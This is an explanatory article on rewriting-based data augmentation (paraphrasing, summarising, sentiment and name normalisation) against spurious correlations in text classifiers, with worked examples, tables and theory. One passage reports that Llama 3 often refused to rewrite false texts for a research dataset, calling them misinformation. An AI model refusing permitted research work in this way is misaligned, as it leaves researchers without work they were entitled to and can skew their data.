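# Data augmentation against spurious correlations in text classification: paraphrasing, summarising and attribute normalisation

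## Shortcuts in text datasets and how rewriting is meant to break them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or true and false news. It learns from texts that people have already labelled, and picks up any feature that correlates with the labels, including features that have no bearing on why a label is right. One remedy is to rewrite the texts so that such a feature no longer correlates with the label. Researchers usually class this as data augmentation.

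In AntiVax, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, tone can serve as a shortcut for telling false tweets from true ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, ran an automatic sentiment classifier on 500 false and 500 true tweets from the collection. It rated 239 of the false tweets negative and 62 positive, and 56 of the true tweets negative and 223 positive. The rest were neutral. Calling every negative tweet false and every positive tweet true would be right for 462 of the 580 tweets with a clear tone, or 80%. A classifier that learns tone from these tweets therefore looks accurate. In Twitter16, an older collection of rumours that the same researchers sampled, false items lean positive and true items lean negative, so the same rule would be right about a third of the time.

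Tone also doesn't follow one pattern across news in general. *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019) found a larger share of negative sentences in false news than in true news. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) started from much the same expectation but found that detectors tended to class neutral articles as true and articles with a marked tone, whether cheerful or angry, as false.

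The link between tone and falsehood in AntiVax is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature of the text and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The feature, here tone, is called the cue, and the part of the text that does bear on the label, here the claim about vaccines, is called the content. A cue becomes a shortcut when a classifier relies on it. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives a toy example with film reviews, in which every favourable review ends in an exclamation mark and no unfavourable one does. The rules "predict favourable if the text ends in an exclamation mark" and "predict favourable if the writer recommends the film" fit those reviews equally well, but only the first would label "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" as favourable.

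An exclamation mark is easy to remove because the verdict stays the same without it. The word "not" is harder because it is essential to the meaning of phrases like "not good", even if it appears with one label far too often in a dataset. Such cues are partly content, so rewriting them away can also remove the evidence for the label.

A classifier may not use a cue even if the cue correlates with the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which cues classifiers use in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They collected ten cues that went with particular labels in a standard dataset, had a language model edit each cue out while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT, a small pretrained language model often turned into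 a classifier, relied on nine of the ten cues, while RoBERTa, a related model with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. Neither model used one pattern that was very strongly associated with its label, with an odds ratio of 10. Frequency counts are therefore a poor guide to which cues are worth rewriting.

### Where the correlations come from

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, though the background does not make a bird a waterbird. Others come from data collection. Training discourages neither kind, because it rewards correct answers regardless of how the classifier reaches them. If a spurious cue is easier to learn than the content, or less noisy, the classifier tends to rely on the cue.

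A widely used fake-news corpus of about 45,000 articles is an extreme case of the second problem. Its true articles all come from the Reuters news agency, and its false ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found the agency's name in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of false articles it catches with the share of articles it labels false that really are. The test was in-distribution, meaning that it used held-out texts drawn the same way as the training texts.

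Out-of-distribution accuracy measures how well a classifier performs on texts from another source, or on texts where the cue relates differently to the label. When Verma tested the trained classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political claims, they ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance, and none did better than always guessing the more common label. Hardly anything they had learned about truth transferred, though some of the drop may come from the change of format, since LIAR consists of short claims and the first corpus of whole articles.

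Deleting the agency's name did not fix the problem. Verma removed it along with the topic labels and the duplicate articles, and F1 fell by about 0.01. After Verma also deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, F1 was still 0.93. The cue was the agency's house style as a whole, with many words each contributing a little.

### The reversed test

A collection from a new source differs from the training data in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to any one cue. The reversed test targets a cue more directly by sorting texts by cue and label, as here with the toned AntiVax tweets, and comparing the groups.

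| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | 239 (fits the link) | 56 (goes against it) |
| Positive tone | 62 (goes against it) | 223 (fits the link) |

In the strictest form of this setup, the classifier is trained only on texts from the two cells that fit the link and tested only on texts from the other two. A classifier that relies only on tone will get every test item wrong, one that relies only on content will do about as well as ever, and one that has learned nothing will be right about half the time.

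Most classifiers use both the cue and the content. Suppose one follows the cue on a share *q* of the texts and judges the rest by content, with accuracy *a*. On the reversed test, every answer that follows the cue is wrong, so its accuracy is (1 − *q*)*a*. On texts that keep the training link, its accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*, so the gap between the two scores is *q*. With two classes, a classifier that judges content at least as well as chance has *a* of at least 0.5, so its accuracy on the reversed test can fall below 50% only if *q* is greater than zero. Guessing would score near 50%, so a score far below that requires a systematic error, which can come from following the cue or something correlated with it, such as topic.

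Wan and colleagues ran such a test using the tone that tweets already had. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, the detector DeBERTa scored 89.7% after training on a random sample and 31.0% after training on texts in which the link between tone and label was the reverse of that in the test set. The test set had only 29 items, so 31.0% means nine right answers, and random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. On AntiVax, DeBERTa hardly used tone as a shortcut, although it was available. Its score fell from 96.1% to 90.2%, a loss of three tweets out of 51.

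The 50% line applies to two classes. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had BERT recognise four emotions in texts where a formal or casual register went with the label. Accuracy fell from 89% to 30% on the "anti-test" set, which reversed that link. Guessing among four equally common classes is right 25% of the time, so the evidence of a shortcut here is the size of the fall. The cues they studied also included particular words or kinds of word, other aspects of writing style, and side topics such as a beer's aroma in a review that the classifier must rate for mouthfeel.

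### Four choices in rewriting

Rewriting is meant to even out the two-by-two table of tone and label. Among the AntiVax tweets, 81% of the negative ones are false, compared with 22% of the positive ones. If the two percentages were equal, tone alone would carry no information about the label. An invented false news item shows how the main methods change a text.

| Method | Text | Tone | Correct label |
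|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Ugh, disgusting: the city has put lead pipes back into our schools. | Negative | False |
| Paraphrasing | It is revolting that our schools have lead plumbing again, thanks to the city. | Negative | False |
| Summarising | City reinstalls lead pipes in schools. | Mostly gone | False |
| Attribute normalisation | The city has put lead pipes back into local schools. | Neutral | False |
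| Cue-flipping edit | Hooray, wonderful: the city has put lead pipes back into our schools. | Positive | False |
| Label-flipping edit | Ugh, disgusting: the city has only now taken the lead pipes out of our schools. | Negative | True |

The methods differ in whether they change the label. Paraphrasing, summarising, attribute normalisation and cue-flipping edits all keep the label unchanged. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes an early cue-flipping edit, which swaps words such as "he" and "she" without changing the correct answer. Adding a tone-flipped copy of each of the 580 toned tweets in AntiVax would put 301 false and 279 true tweets in each row of the table, so tone would no longer predict whether a tweet is true or false.

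Label-flipping edits instead break the shortcut by keeping the cue and changing the content. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses them against word pairs that are associated with one label in natural language inference. A language model makes a small change to the first sentence so that a different label becomes correct, and the same word pair then appears with two conflicting labels. The difficulty is that someone has to know the new label, which takes careful reading for a pair of sentences but knowledge of what happened for a news item.

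A second choice is whether to specify the cue in advance. Attribute normalisation and cue-flipping edits require this. They can handle that cue thoroughly, but they leave any cue that nobody has thought of in the text. They suit Verma's corpus poorly, because the cue there was an entire house style. Paraphrasing and summarising don't require anyone to identify cues first, but they may not remove a particular cue. The paraphrase in the table, for example, is as angry as the original.

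Rewritten texts can be added to the originals or replace them in the training data. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, describe augmentation as the artificial enlargement of the training data, which suggests adding. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, swapped gender words in large bodies of text and objected to adding because a corpus in which almost every sentence appears twice has word frequencies unlike those of natural language. They preferred to swap the gender words in each document in place with a probability of one half, which mixes the gender cue across documents without duplicating any text.

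For attribute normalisation, it matters a great deal whether the rewritten texts are added to the originals or replace them. If a neutral copy of every AntiVax tweet is added, a negative tweet in the training data is still false 81% of the time. The neutral copies weaken the link between tone and label, but the classifier can still learn it. If the copies replace the originals, there are no toned tweets to learn the link from. However, the classifier is then never trained on a tweet as a person wrote it, which may reduce its accuracy on ordinary texts.

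The last choice is whether to rewrite the training texts, the test texts or both. Rewriting only the training texts produces a classifier that can take incoming texts unchanged, though one trained on neutral prose may handle an angry tweet unpredictably. Rewriting only the test texts leaves the shortcut in the classifier and tries to remove the cue that triggers it. With tone that could backfire, because a detector that treats neutral wording as a sign of truth will be more likely to label a false story true once it has been rewritten in a neutral tone.

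Much of what this literature calls augmentation replaces the original texts with rewritten ones both before training and before classification, which keeps the training and test texts alike. Wan and colleagues, for example, use the word for a method that rewrites every text at both stages. The dataset does not grow, and the classifier sees only texts that a language model wrote. Each new text must therefore go through the language model before it can be classified, and any mistake in the rewrite is passed on to the classifier. A gain in accuracy is also harder to interpret, because it may come from a better classifier or from cleaner test texts.

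### Remedies that leave the text alone

Alternatives to rewriting change the training procedure and leave the text as it is. Reweighting gives more influence to examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, often by first training a model on the cues alone and then giving less weight to the examples it gets right. Balancing equalises the number of examples for each combination of cue and label. Penalties added during training discourage the classifier from using the cue, and erasure methods remove the cue from its internal representation of the text. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) changes only the instruction, telling a language model during training to rely on the cue. When tested on restaurant reviews in which the link between cue and label was reversed, the best such instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of the older methods and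 found that none was best overall. Reweighting with a cue-only model did best in natural language inference, where it raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on a test set built to detect reliance on shared words. For toxic comments, the best method was to retrain the classifier's last layer on balanced groups, which raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 59% to 72%.

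## How texts are paraphrased, summarised and normalised

Most rewriting methods follow similar steps. A researcher chooses a cue to remove, or decides not to target one, and writes an instruction for a language model. The model rewrites the texts, and a filter drops any rewrite that changed the label or kept the cue. The researcher then adds the remaining rewrites to the training data or replaces the originals with them.

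The following post, from the news page of an imaginary town, is invented, as are the rewritten versions of it further on.

> Unbelievable! Our spineless council in Port Ellery quietly voted last night to close the only night clinic in town, and the nurses had to find out from a reporter. Shame on every one of them!!

Suppose the council did vote without notice and the nurses did hear about it from a reporter, but the vote was only to shorten the clinic's hours. The correct label is then "false" because of the word "close". The anger, the insult, the exclamation marks and the topic of health care might all correlate with the label in some dataset, but the post would be just as false without them.

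### From cue to finished dataset

Researchers often pick the cue by hand, as Wan and colleagues did with sentiment, but Ravuru and Srivastava automated the choice. They showed a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asked for recurring surface patterns that the task did not logically require. For each pattern, the model also wrote a rule that a computer can run on any text. For the Port Ellery post, the rule might check for two exclamation marks in a row. Ravuru and Srivastava then split the training data in two, looked for links between rules and labels in one part, and kept a link only if it reappeared in the other. They also dropped patterns that appeared in too many of the texts with one label, since such a pattern may be part of what the label means.

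A cue went on to the editing stage only if the classifier wrongly predicted the cue's usual label more often when the cue was present than when it was absent. For film reviews, the procedure found no cue that the classifier exploited, and debiasing against the candidate cues did not help. Such rules are easier to write for a word or a punctuation mark than for an angry tone.

Wan and colleagues gave the language model only a few sentences of instruction for each method. They asked for a paraphrase with the same content, a version with the same content in an emotionally neutral form, or a summary with as much information about the facts as possible. For the summary, they also told the model to avoid "sentiments, intonation, and other factors affecting the factuality". They therefore asked it to remove tone as well as shorten the text, so if the summaries lose more anger than the paraphrases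 do, the shortening may not be the reason.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, define an ideal editor for changing one cue in a text. It takes a text and a value for the cue, such as "neutral", and returns a text in which the cue has that value and the content is unchanged. In practice they prompt a language model to change only the parts of the text that express the cue. Length and fluency can still change along with the cue, because one value may need only a small, natural substitution and another a longer or clumsier rewrite.

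Rewriting can also create a spurious cue. When Wan and colleagues prompted Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, to rewrite texts as a young or elderly person, or a man or woman, it often refused to rewrite false texts on the grounds that they contained misinformation. If those refusals stayed in the training data, a classifier could learn to label refusals as false, a stronger shortcut than most of those that rewriting is meant to remove.

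A filter can catch refusals and other failures. Ravuru and Srivastava had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit a cue out of each text, then used an exact rule for detecting the cue to confirm that it was gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the edit had preserved the meaning relevant to the label. They sent rejected edits back to GPT-4o with an explanation and a record of the earlier attempts, until an edit passed or the attempts ran out. They used the edits to test classifiers, but the same process could prepare training data. For tone, a sentiment classifier would have to replace the exact rule, and it makes mistakes.

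Dropping the failures can skew the data. If the language model fails more often on furious posts than on calm ones, and the furious posts are mostly false, the filtered data will contain fewer false posts, and those that remain will be milder. Texts that await classification can't be dropped, so when a rewrite fails, the system must classify either the original text or an imperfect rewrite.

The last step is to add the rewrites to the original texts or replace the originals with them. *Empowering Large Language Models for Textual Data Augmentation* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds them and gives each rewrite the same label as its original. *CoBA* (2025) also adds its rewrites, but it changes who did what to whom in the text and assigns a different label.

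Replacing training texts with versions in a different style does little harm when the label depends on the subject, but it can remove the evidence for a label that depends on how someone writes. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested several ways of disguising who wrote a post, by training a small version of BERT on the rewritten posts and testing it on unaltered ones. When the label was the subject of a post on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, all but one of the rewriting methods scored within 0.3 points of training on the originals. The methods differed most when the label was how confused a student on an online course seemed, because confusion shows largely in emotion and register.

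### Paraphrasing

Long before they could ask a language model to reword training texts, researchers replaced words with synonyms, or inserted, deleted and swapped words at random. These methods need little computation but ignore context, so a thesaurus might wrongly replace "close" with "near" in the Port Ellery post. Bayer and colleagues define the "safety" of an operation as the probability that it leaves the label correct. In sentiment analysis, replacing a name is usually safe, but adding words at random is less safe because one extra "not" can reverse the meaning.

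Round-trip translation, also called back-translation, improved on earlier methods. A translation system translates the text into another language and back, which tends to change the wording but keep the meaning. Other methods hid some words and had a model such as BERT fill the gaps. A researcher can simply ask an instruction-following language model for a paraphrase.

Newer methods don't always help more. Bayer and colleagues cite evidence that many augmentation methods bring no gain to large pretrained models, which already give the same answer when the wording changes slightly. Li and colleagues compared old and new methods on 26 tasks with 16 training examples each, with GPT-3.5 Turbo doing the prompted rewriting. They trained classifiers of three sizes and averaged the scores within each of four groups of tasks, which gives twelve comparisons. Prompted paraphrasing beat training without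 augmentation in seven of them and did worse in five, including all four with the largest classifier. An ordinary translation model did better than a prompted one at round-trip translation in five of the twelve.

The choice of instruction made a large difference. Li and colleagues also had the language model write its own instructions, kept 51 of them, and trained a second model to pick one for each task. On one group of classification tasks, the smallest classifier scored 44.8 without augmentation, 45.6 with the hand-written paraphrasing instruction and 51.7 with the chosen instructions, many of which were also forms of paraphrasing. These tasks had little training data, and the comparison did not test for shortcuts, so the results are evidence about small datasets more than about spurious correlations.

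A paraphrase of the Port Ellery post might read:

> I can't believe it! Port Ellery's gutless councillors held a vote on the quiet last night to shut the town's sole night clinic, and its nurses had to hear about it from a journalist. They should all be ashamed!

The rewrite removes particular words such as "spineless" and the double exclamation mark, but keeps the anger, the insult, the informal style, the town and the topic. The content is fairly safe because every claim in the original has a counterpart in the rewrite, but changing even one phrase, such as "close" to "cut back", would make the post true and its label wrong.

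A paraphrase should keep the original's meaning, and contempt for the council is arguably part of what this post means. A language model that keeps the anger has therefore followed the instruction to paraphrase. The model also can't change the topic without changing the claim. Wan and colleagues added positive or negative sentiment to texts and likewise found that paraphrasing did not remove it, but summarising and neutral rewriting did.

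Paraphrasing works better on cues in word choice. Wan and colleagues noticed that their paraphrases tended towards the same phrases, such as "following the Paris shooting", even when the originals were worded differently. When a model rewords every text in its own style, the words that particular writers or outlets favour can become less common.

### Summarising

A summary of the post could be a single sentence:

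> Port Ellery's council voted last night to close the town's only night clinic.

The summary drops the anger, the insult, the exclamation marks, the informal style and the story about the nurses, but keeps the town and the topic. It also keeps the false claim, so the label still fits, but that is partly luck. If the council really had voted to close the clinic and the story about the nurses was the false part, the summary would be a true sentence labelled "false". Without information about which claim is false, a model can't reliably keep the right one.

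Summaries can keep some of the tone too. Wan and colleagues give an example with two versions of a post about young men clearing up after a riot, one uplifting and one angry. In the summary of the uplifting version, the men are "involved in restoring order", while in the summary of the angry one they are "forced to clean up" after a riot that caused "destruction and chaos". A reader could still tell which summary came from which version, and a classifier might too.

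*Summarization-based Data Augmentation for Document Classification* (Wang and Yoshinaga, 2023) introduces SUMMaug, a method meant to make classifiers more accurate on long documents rather than to remove spurious correlations. SUMMaug trains a classifier first on summaries of the training documents, which it treats as easier examples, and then on the full documents. Training on easier examples before harder ones is called curriculum learning. The trained classifier can label new documents without summarising them first.

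Wang and Yoshinaga tried SUMMaug on IMDb film reviews, using a summarising model trained on news articles. The summaries in its training data mostly reused sentences from the articles, which makes the model less likely to invent facts. However, reused sentences also keep their tone. One reviewer thought a film had a good story but terrible acting, and spent most of the review objecting to how the film portrayed his father. The summary kept the harsh verdict on the acting but dropped nearly all of the explanation, so a mildly negative review became a strongly negative one.

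A summary like that may no longer match the original rating. SUMMaug can therefore merge labels while the classifier trains on summaries. For reviews with ten possible ratings, Wang and Yoshinaga merged the lower five into "negative" and the upper five into "positive", then used all ten ratings for the full reviews.

With all 108,670 training reviews, this raised accuracy on the ten ratings from 56.6% to 57.6%. Mixing the summaries with the full reviews from the start, with all ten labels, lowered it to 55.8%. Training on the summaries first without merging labels gave 57.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on merging. With only 1,500 reviews, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 42.1%, and the standard deviation across five runs fell more sharply, from 8.5 points to 1.5. On a simpler task with two labels and 1,500 reviews, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.8%.

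These gains are modest and come from one kind of text, and they don't show that summaries stop a classifier from learning shortcuts. SUMMaug ends by training on the original texts, where the classifier can pick up any shortcut the summaries left out.

### Normalising a named cue

With sentiment set to neutral, the post keeps nearly all of its detail:

> Port Ellery's council voted last night to close the town's only night clinic. The vote was not announced in advance, and the clinic's nurses learned of it from a reporter.

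The rewrite removes the anger, the insult and the exclamation marks but keeps the town, the topic, the level of detail and the order of the claims. The danger is that small changes in wording can alter what the post asserts. Replacing "quietly" with "not announced in advance" turns a vague accusation into a definite claim that someone could check. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the rewritten version of a gushing post about a shark on a Houston freeway added "according to reports" before the sighting, so the statement could be true even if there was never a shark.

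Neutral wording may also be correlated with the label. The correlation hardly exists in AntiVax, where 199 of the false tweets and 221 of the true ones are neutral. It is stronger in one of the two collections that Wan and colleagues took from the dataset-sharing website Kaggle, where their sentiment classifier rated 343 of 500 false items as neutral but only 213 of 500 true ones. Under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, a classifier trained on the original texts of that collection would multiply the odds that a neutral rewrite is false by 343/213, or about 1.6, compared with the odds based on content alone. Neutralising the training texts as well avoids this.

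Matton and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably identify a truly neutral value. When they rewrite only at test time, they prefer to produce one version of the text for each value of the cue and average the classifier's predictions. For the Port Ellery post, that would mean classifying an angry, a neutral and a cheerful version. This method requires more rewriting for each text.

Names and other nouns can be cues too. In *NormNet*, Peng and Sun (2023) describe an ordinary classifier that mislabelled the opinion of the coffee in "The coffee is ok, but the service is slow", which should be "neutral". They suspected that the word "coffee" caused the error, because it appeared only in positive examples in the training data. NormNet turns the sentence into "A is ok, but B is slow", which keeps the opinion but hides what it is about.

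NormNet replaces phrases that are hard to guess from their context. It finds the noun phrases in a sentence, hides one and uses a pretrained language model to estimate the probability *p* of each hidden word, or piece of a word, from the rest. The phrase's score is the average of −log *p* over those pieces. A piece with a probability of one half contributes about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand about 6.9. A high score suggests that many other phrases could have stood in the same place, so NormNet replaces any phrase that scores above a threshold with a letter. Repeated phrases get the same letter, so the text still shows when two sentences mention the same thing. Peng and Sun set the threshold so that 70% of the names in the training data would be replaced, and normalised both the training and the test texts.

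NormNet helped more on unfamiliar data. Peng and Sun used two datasets in which a classifier must judge the writer's opinion of a particular thing, such as the service in a restaurant. Within each dataset, NormNet raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 72.2% in one direction and from 81.2% to 84.0% in the other. Adding copies in which other plausible phrases replaced the originals helped less, giving 70.2% and 82.7%. The results were weaker in natural language inference. Accuracy on one transfer test rose from 30.3% to 32.5%, but guessing among the three possible labels would have been right about a third of the time.

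Replacing more phrases helped only up to a point. In the opinion tests, accuracy fell slightly when NormNet replaced 90% of names instead of 80%. Peng and Sun suggest that some common words, such as "sunshine", carry useful information about whether an opinion is positive.

The loss would be much worse for news. NormNet might turn the Port Ellery post into something like "A quietly voted to close B, and C had to find out from D". This keeps the tone and structure, but nobody could tell whether it is true. Replacing only the town's name would do less harm, but even that name is partly content, because a council may have voted to close a clinic in one town and not in another. Which words count as cues depends on the task, so a noun that is a distraction in a review may be essential to a news item.

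Dialect normalisation raises a similar problem. It would rewrite every text in one variety of a language, usually the standard one, so that a classifier for, say, abusive comments could not use dialect as a shortcut. But the standard variety doesn't always mark the same distinctions. In African American English, "she been married", with stress on "been", means that she has been married for a long time and still is. The obvious standard version, "she has been married", suggests that the marriage may be over. Also, if only the training texts are standardised, the classifier will have to process dialect it wasn't trained on, and any resulting errors will affect the people who write in it.

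### The operations compared

The table includes edits that flip a cue or a label, because making them requires different knowledge from the other operations. The entries under "can damage" show what can go wrong if no filter catches the mistake.

| Operation | Needs to know | Removes | Can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement and random word edits | Nothing about the cue | Some individual words | Grammar, and the label if a decisive word changes |
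| Round-trip translation | Nothing about the cue | Particular wording | Fine distinctions of meaning |
| Prompted paraphrasing | Nothing about the cue | Word choice, but often not tone or topic | A decisive word |
| Summarising | Which content matters for the label | Side details, and much of the tone if the instruction asks for it | The detail that decides the label, and the fit of finely graded labels |
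| Sentiment normalisation | That sentiment is the cue, and what counts as neutral | Emotional wording | The strength of a claim, and any label that depends on emotion |
| Name normalisation | Which words are names | People, places and organisations | Who or where a claim is about |
| NormNet | How easy each noun phrase is to guess | Names and much of the topic | Any meaning that the nouns carry |
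| Dialect normalisation | Which features belong to the dialect, and a target variety | Dialect features | Distinctions that the target variety doesn't mark |
| Cue-flipping edit | The cue and its opposite value | The link between cue and label, once the dataset has both versions | Content that overlaps with the cue |
| Label-flipping edit | What would make another label correct | The link between cue and label, by pairing the same cue with another label | The accuracy of the new label |

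## What theory says rewriting can and cannot fix

Whether rewriting can break a shortcut depends on how the cue came to be correlated with the label. Researchers often draw this as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the graph that Matton and colleagues use, arrows run from the label to the content, from the content to the text, and from the cue to the text. A dashed line between the label and the cue shows that they are correlated although neither causes the other. In a collection of news posts, for example, whether a story is made up affects what it claims, and the claims and the writer's mood both affect the wording. Mood and falsehood are correlated only because of how the posts were collected.

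*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applies the same graph to hospital notes. The patient's condition determines the medical content of a note, and the writing style of the doctor or nurse is the cue. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular staff, so style and condition are correlated. Another hospital will assign its patients differently, which changes the dashed line in the graph but none of the arrows.

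If only the dashed line can change, a classifier that judges by content alone has the same accuracy everywhere. Feder and colleagues prove that no classifier has better worst-case accuracy than the best classifier of this kind. Rewriting therefore aims to produce training data from which a classifier learns to judge by content alone.

### How far a cue moves a prediction

The graph also gives the size of the shortcut. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Let *Y* = 1 mean that a post is false, and let *s* be its tone. Once the label is known, the tone in this graph carries no further information about the content. Bayes' rule then lets the evidence from content and tone multiply, so their log-odds add:

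log-odds given the whole text = log-odds given the content + λ(*s*), where λ(*s*) = log [P(*s* | *Y* = 1) / P(*s* | *Y* = 0)]

The term λ(*s*) compares how common the tone is among false posts and among true ones in the training data. It is positive when the tone is more common among false posts and zero when it is equally common in both.

Suppose that 95% of false posts are angry and 95% of true posts are calm. For an angry post, λ is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and for a calm one it is −2.94. Take a post whose content alone makes it 70% likely to be false, or odds of 2.33. An angry tone multiplies the odds by 19, so the classifier puts the probability at 0.98 and labels the post false. A calm tone divides the odds by 19, so the probability drops to 0.11 and the classifier labels the same claim true.

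The link can be much weaker in real collections. The AntiVax counts give a λ of about 1.45 for a negative tone. A tweet with the same 70% content would score 0.91 if its tone were negative and 0.39 if it were positive. Content that pointed to "true" with more than 81% certainty would outweigh the negative tone.

The formula describes an ideal learner, whose predictions match the probabilities in its training data exactly. A real classifier may use the cue more than the ideal learner would or, like DeBERTa on AntiVax, much less. The formula also requires every combination of cue and label to occur in training, and it fails if tone and content are correlated within a class. If false posts about vaccine injuries are angrier than false posts about vaccine prices, anger is evidence of the topic as well as the label, and no single λ applies to all posts.

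### What each kind of rewriting does to the shortcut

When the two classes mirror each other, as in the example, λ depends only on the share of training texts in which the cue agrees with the label. If that share is *p*, then λ = log [*p*/(1 − *p*)]. We can therefore calculate a rewriting method's effect by counting how often the cue agrees with the label in the resulting training set. The last two columns of the table give the score of the post with 70% content.

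| Training data | Cue agrees with label | λ | Score if angry | Score if calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95% | 2.94 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Paraphrases that keep the tone, added or replacing | 95% | 2.94 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Paraphrases with a random tone, added | 72.5% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases with a random tone, replacing | 50% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tone-flipped copies, 80% successful, added | 59% | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
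| Tone-flipped copies, all successful, added | 50% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tone-flipped copies, all successful, replacing | 5% | −2.94 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Paraphrases that keep the tone do not weaken the link between tone and label, no matter how many are added. If the paraphrases randomise the tone but the originals stay in the training data, enough of the link remains to change the classifier's verdict on this post. Nine such paraphrases of each text would reduce λ to 0.18, and only dropping the originals would reduce it to zero.

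Tone-flipped copies, by contrast, should be added to the originals rather than replace them. Adding one successfully flipped copy of each text balances the data exactly, but if the copies replace the originals, the classifier learns the shortcut in reverse. Flipping a random half of the texts in place, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did with gender words, avoids this reversal.

The row for edits that succeed 80% of the time shows the effect of imperfect editing. Among 100 false posts, 95 are angry and 5 calm. Editing produces calm copies of 76 angry posts and angry copies of 4 calm ones, and the other 20 copies keep their original tone. Together, the originals and copies make 118 angry posts and 82 calm ones. A filter that drops every failed copy would leave 99 angry and 81 calm, for a λ of 0.20. To reach zero, the filter must also drop the original of each failed copy.

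Label-flipping edits can also balance the data, but they cause a different problem when they fail, because a copy whose content did not really change gets the wrong label.

Setting every tone to neutral fits the table less well. Adding neutral copies of the posts leaves λ at 2.94 for angry posts and −2.94 for calm ones. If the copies replace the originals, λ is undefined for angry posts, so the formula gives no prediction for a new angry post that has not been neutralised.

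When the classifier has already learned the shortcut and only the test texts can change, the same formula applies. Rewriting every post in an angry tone adds 2.94 to every score in log-odds. The posts stay in the correct order, but one whose content makes it only 30% likely to be false now scores 0.89. Averaging the scores of an angry and a calm version works better. A post whose content makes it 70% likely to be false scores 0.98 when angry and 0.11 when calm. The average is 0.54, so the classification is correct, although the probability is too low. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the order, and that the correct weights are the shares of each tone among training texts with the same content. Here those shares are 68% angry and 32% calm, and weighting the two scores by them gives exactly 0.70. Someone without the training data has to estimate the shares, which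 requires further assumptions about the language model and the edits.

### What ignoring the cue costs

A cue that predicts the label in training also predicts it in new text from the same source, so a classifier that ignores the cue loses useful information. Suppose content alone gives the right label for 80% of posts, and tone alone for 95%. A classifier that follows tone scores 95% on data like the training set, but 5% on a reversed test where tone and label agree only 5% of the time. A classifier that uses only content scores 80% on both. Ignoring tone lowers accuracy by 15 points on data like the training set and raises it by 75 points on the reversed test.

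Few real shifts reverse a correlation so completely. The tone-following classifier is right whenever tone and label agree, so a classifier that ignores tone and is 80% accurate does better only if they agree in fewer than 80% of the new texts. If agreement falls from 95% to 85%, following tone is still more accurate.

The figures also depend on how the evidence is spread over the texts. They assume that the content is 80% reliable in every post, so an ideal classifier always follows the tone when the two conflict. Suppose instead that the content determines the label in 60% of posts and gives no information about it in the other 40%. A classifier that uses only the content is still right 80% of the time. But an ideal classifier now uses the tone only in the posts where the content is uninformative, and scores 98% in-distribution and 62% on the reversed test. Ignoring the tone then lowers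 the in-distribution score by 18 points and raises the reversed score by the same amount. A large gain on a reversed test suggests that the classifier was following the cue over the content in much of the dataset.

Removing the cue does not reduce accuracy if the content of every text is strong enough to overrule it, because the predictions are then the same with or without the cue. With a λ of 2.94, the content of every post would have to make one label more than 95% probable on its own. In the limiting case, where the content fully determines the label, an ideal classifier would have no reason to use the cue and would pass the reversed test without any rewriting. Real classifiers often fail such tests even when a careful reader could tell the label from the content, so something besides the correlation must make them rely on the cue.

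### Why a classifier uses a cue it doesn't need

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on noise. In its deliberately simple model, a hidden common cause affects two numerical features, one standing for the content and one for the cue. Only the content feature affects the label, so here the text causes the label, as when an annotator labels a document after reading it. Linear regression on enough data then gives the cue a weight of zero, even though the cue correlates with the label.

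This changes when the regression uses a measurement of the content that contains random error. The error removes some of the information about the content, and the cue can supply part of what is missing because the cue and the content share a cause. With every coefficient and variance in the model set to 1, the weights are as follows.

| Noise variance on content | Noise variance on cue | Weight on content | Weight on cue |
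|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

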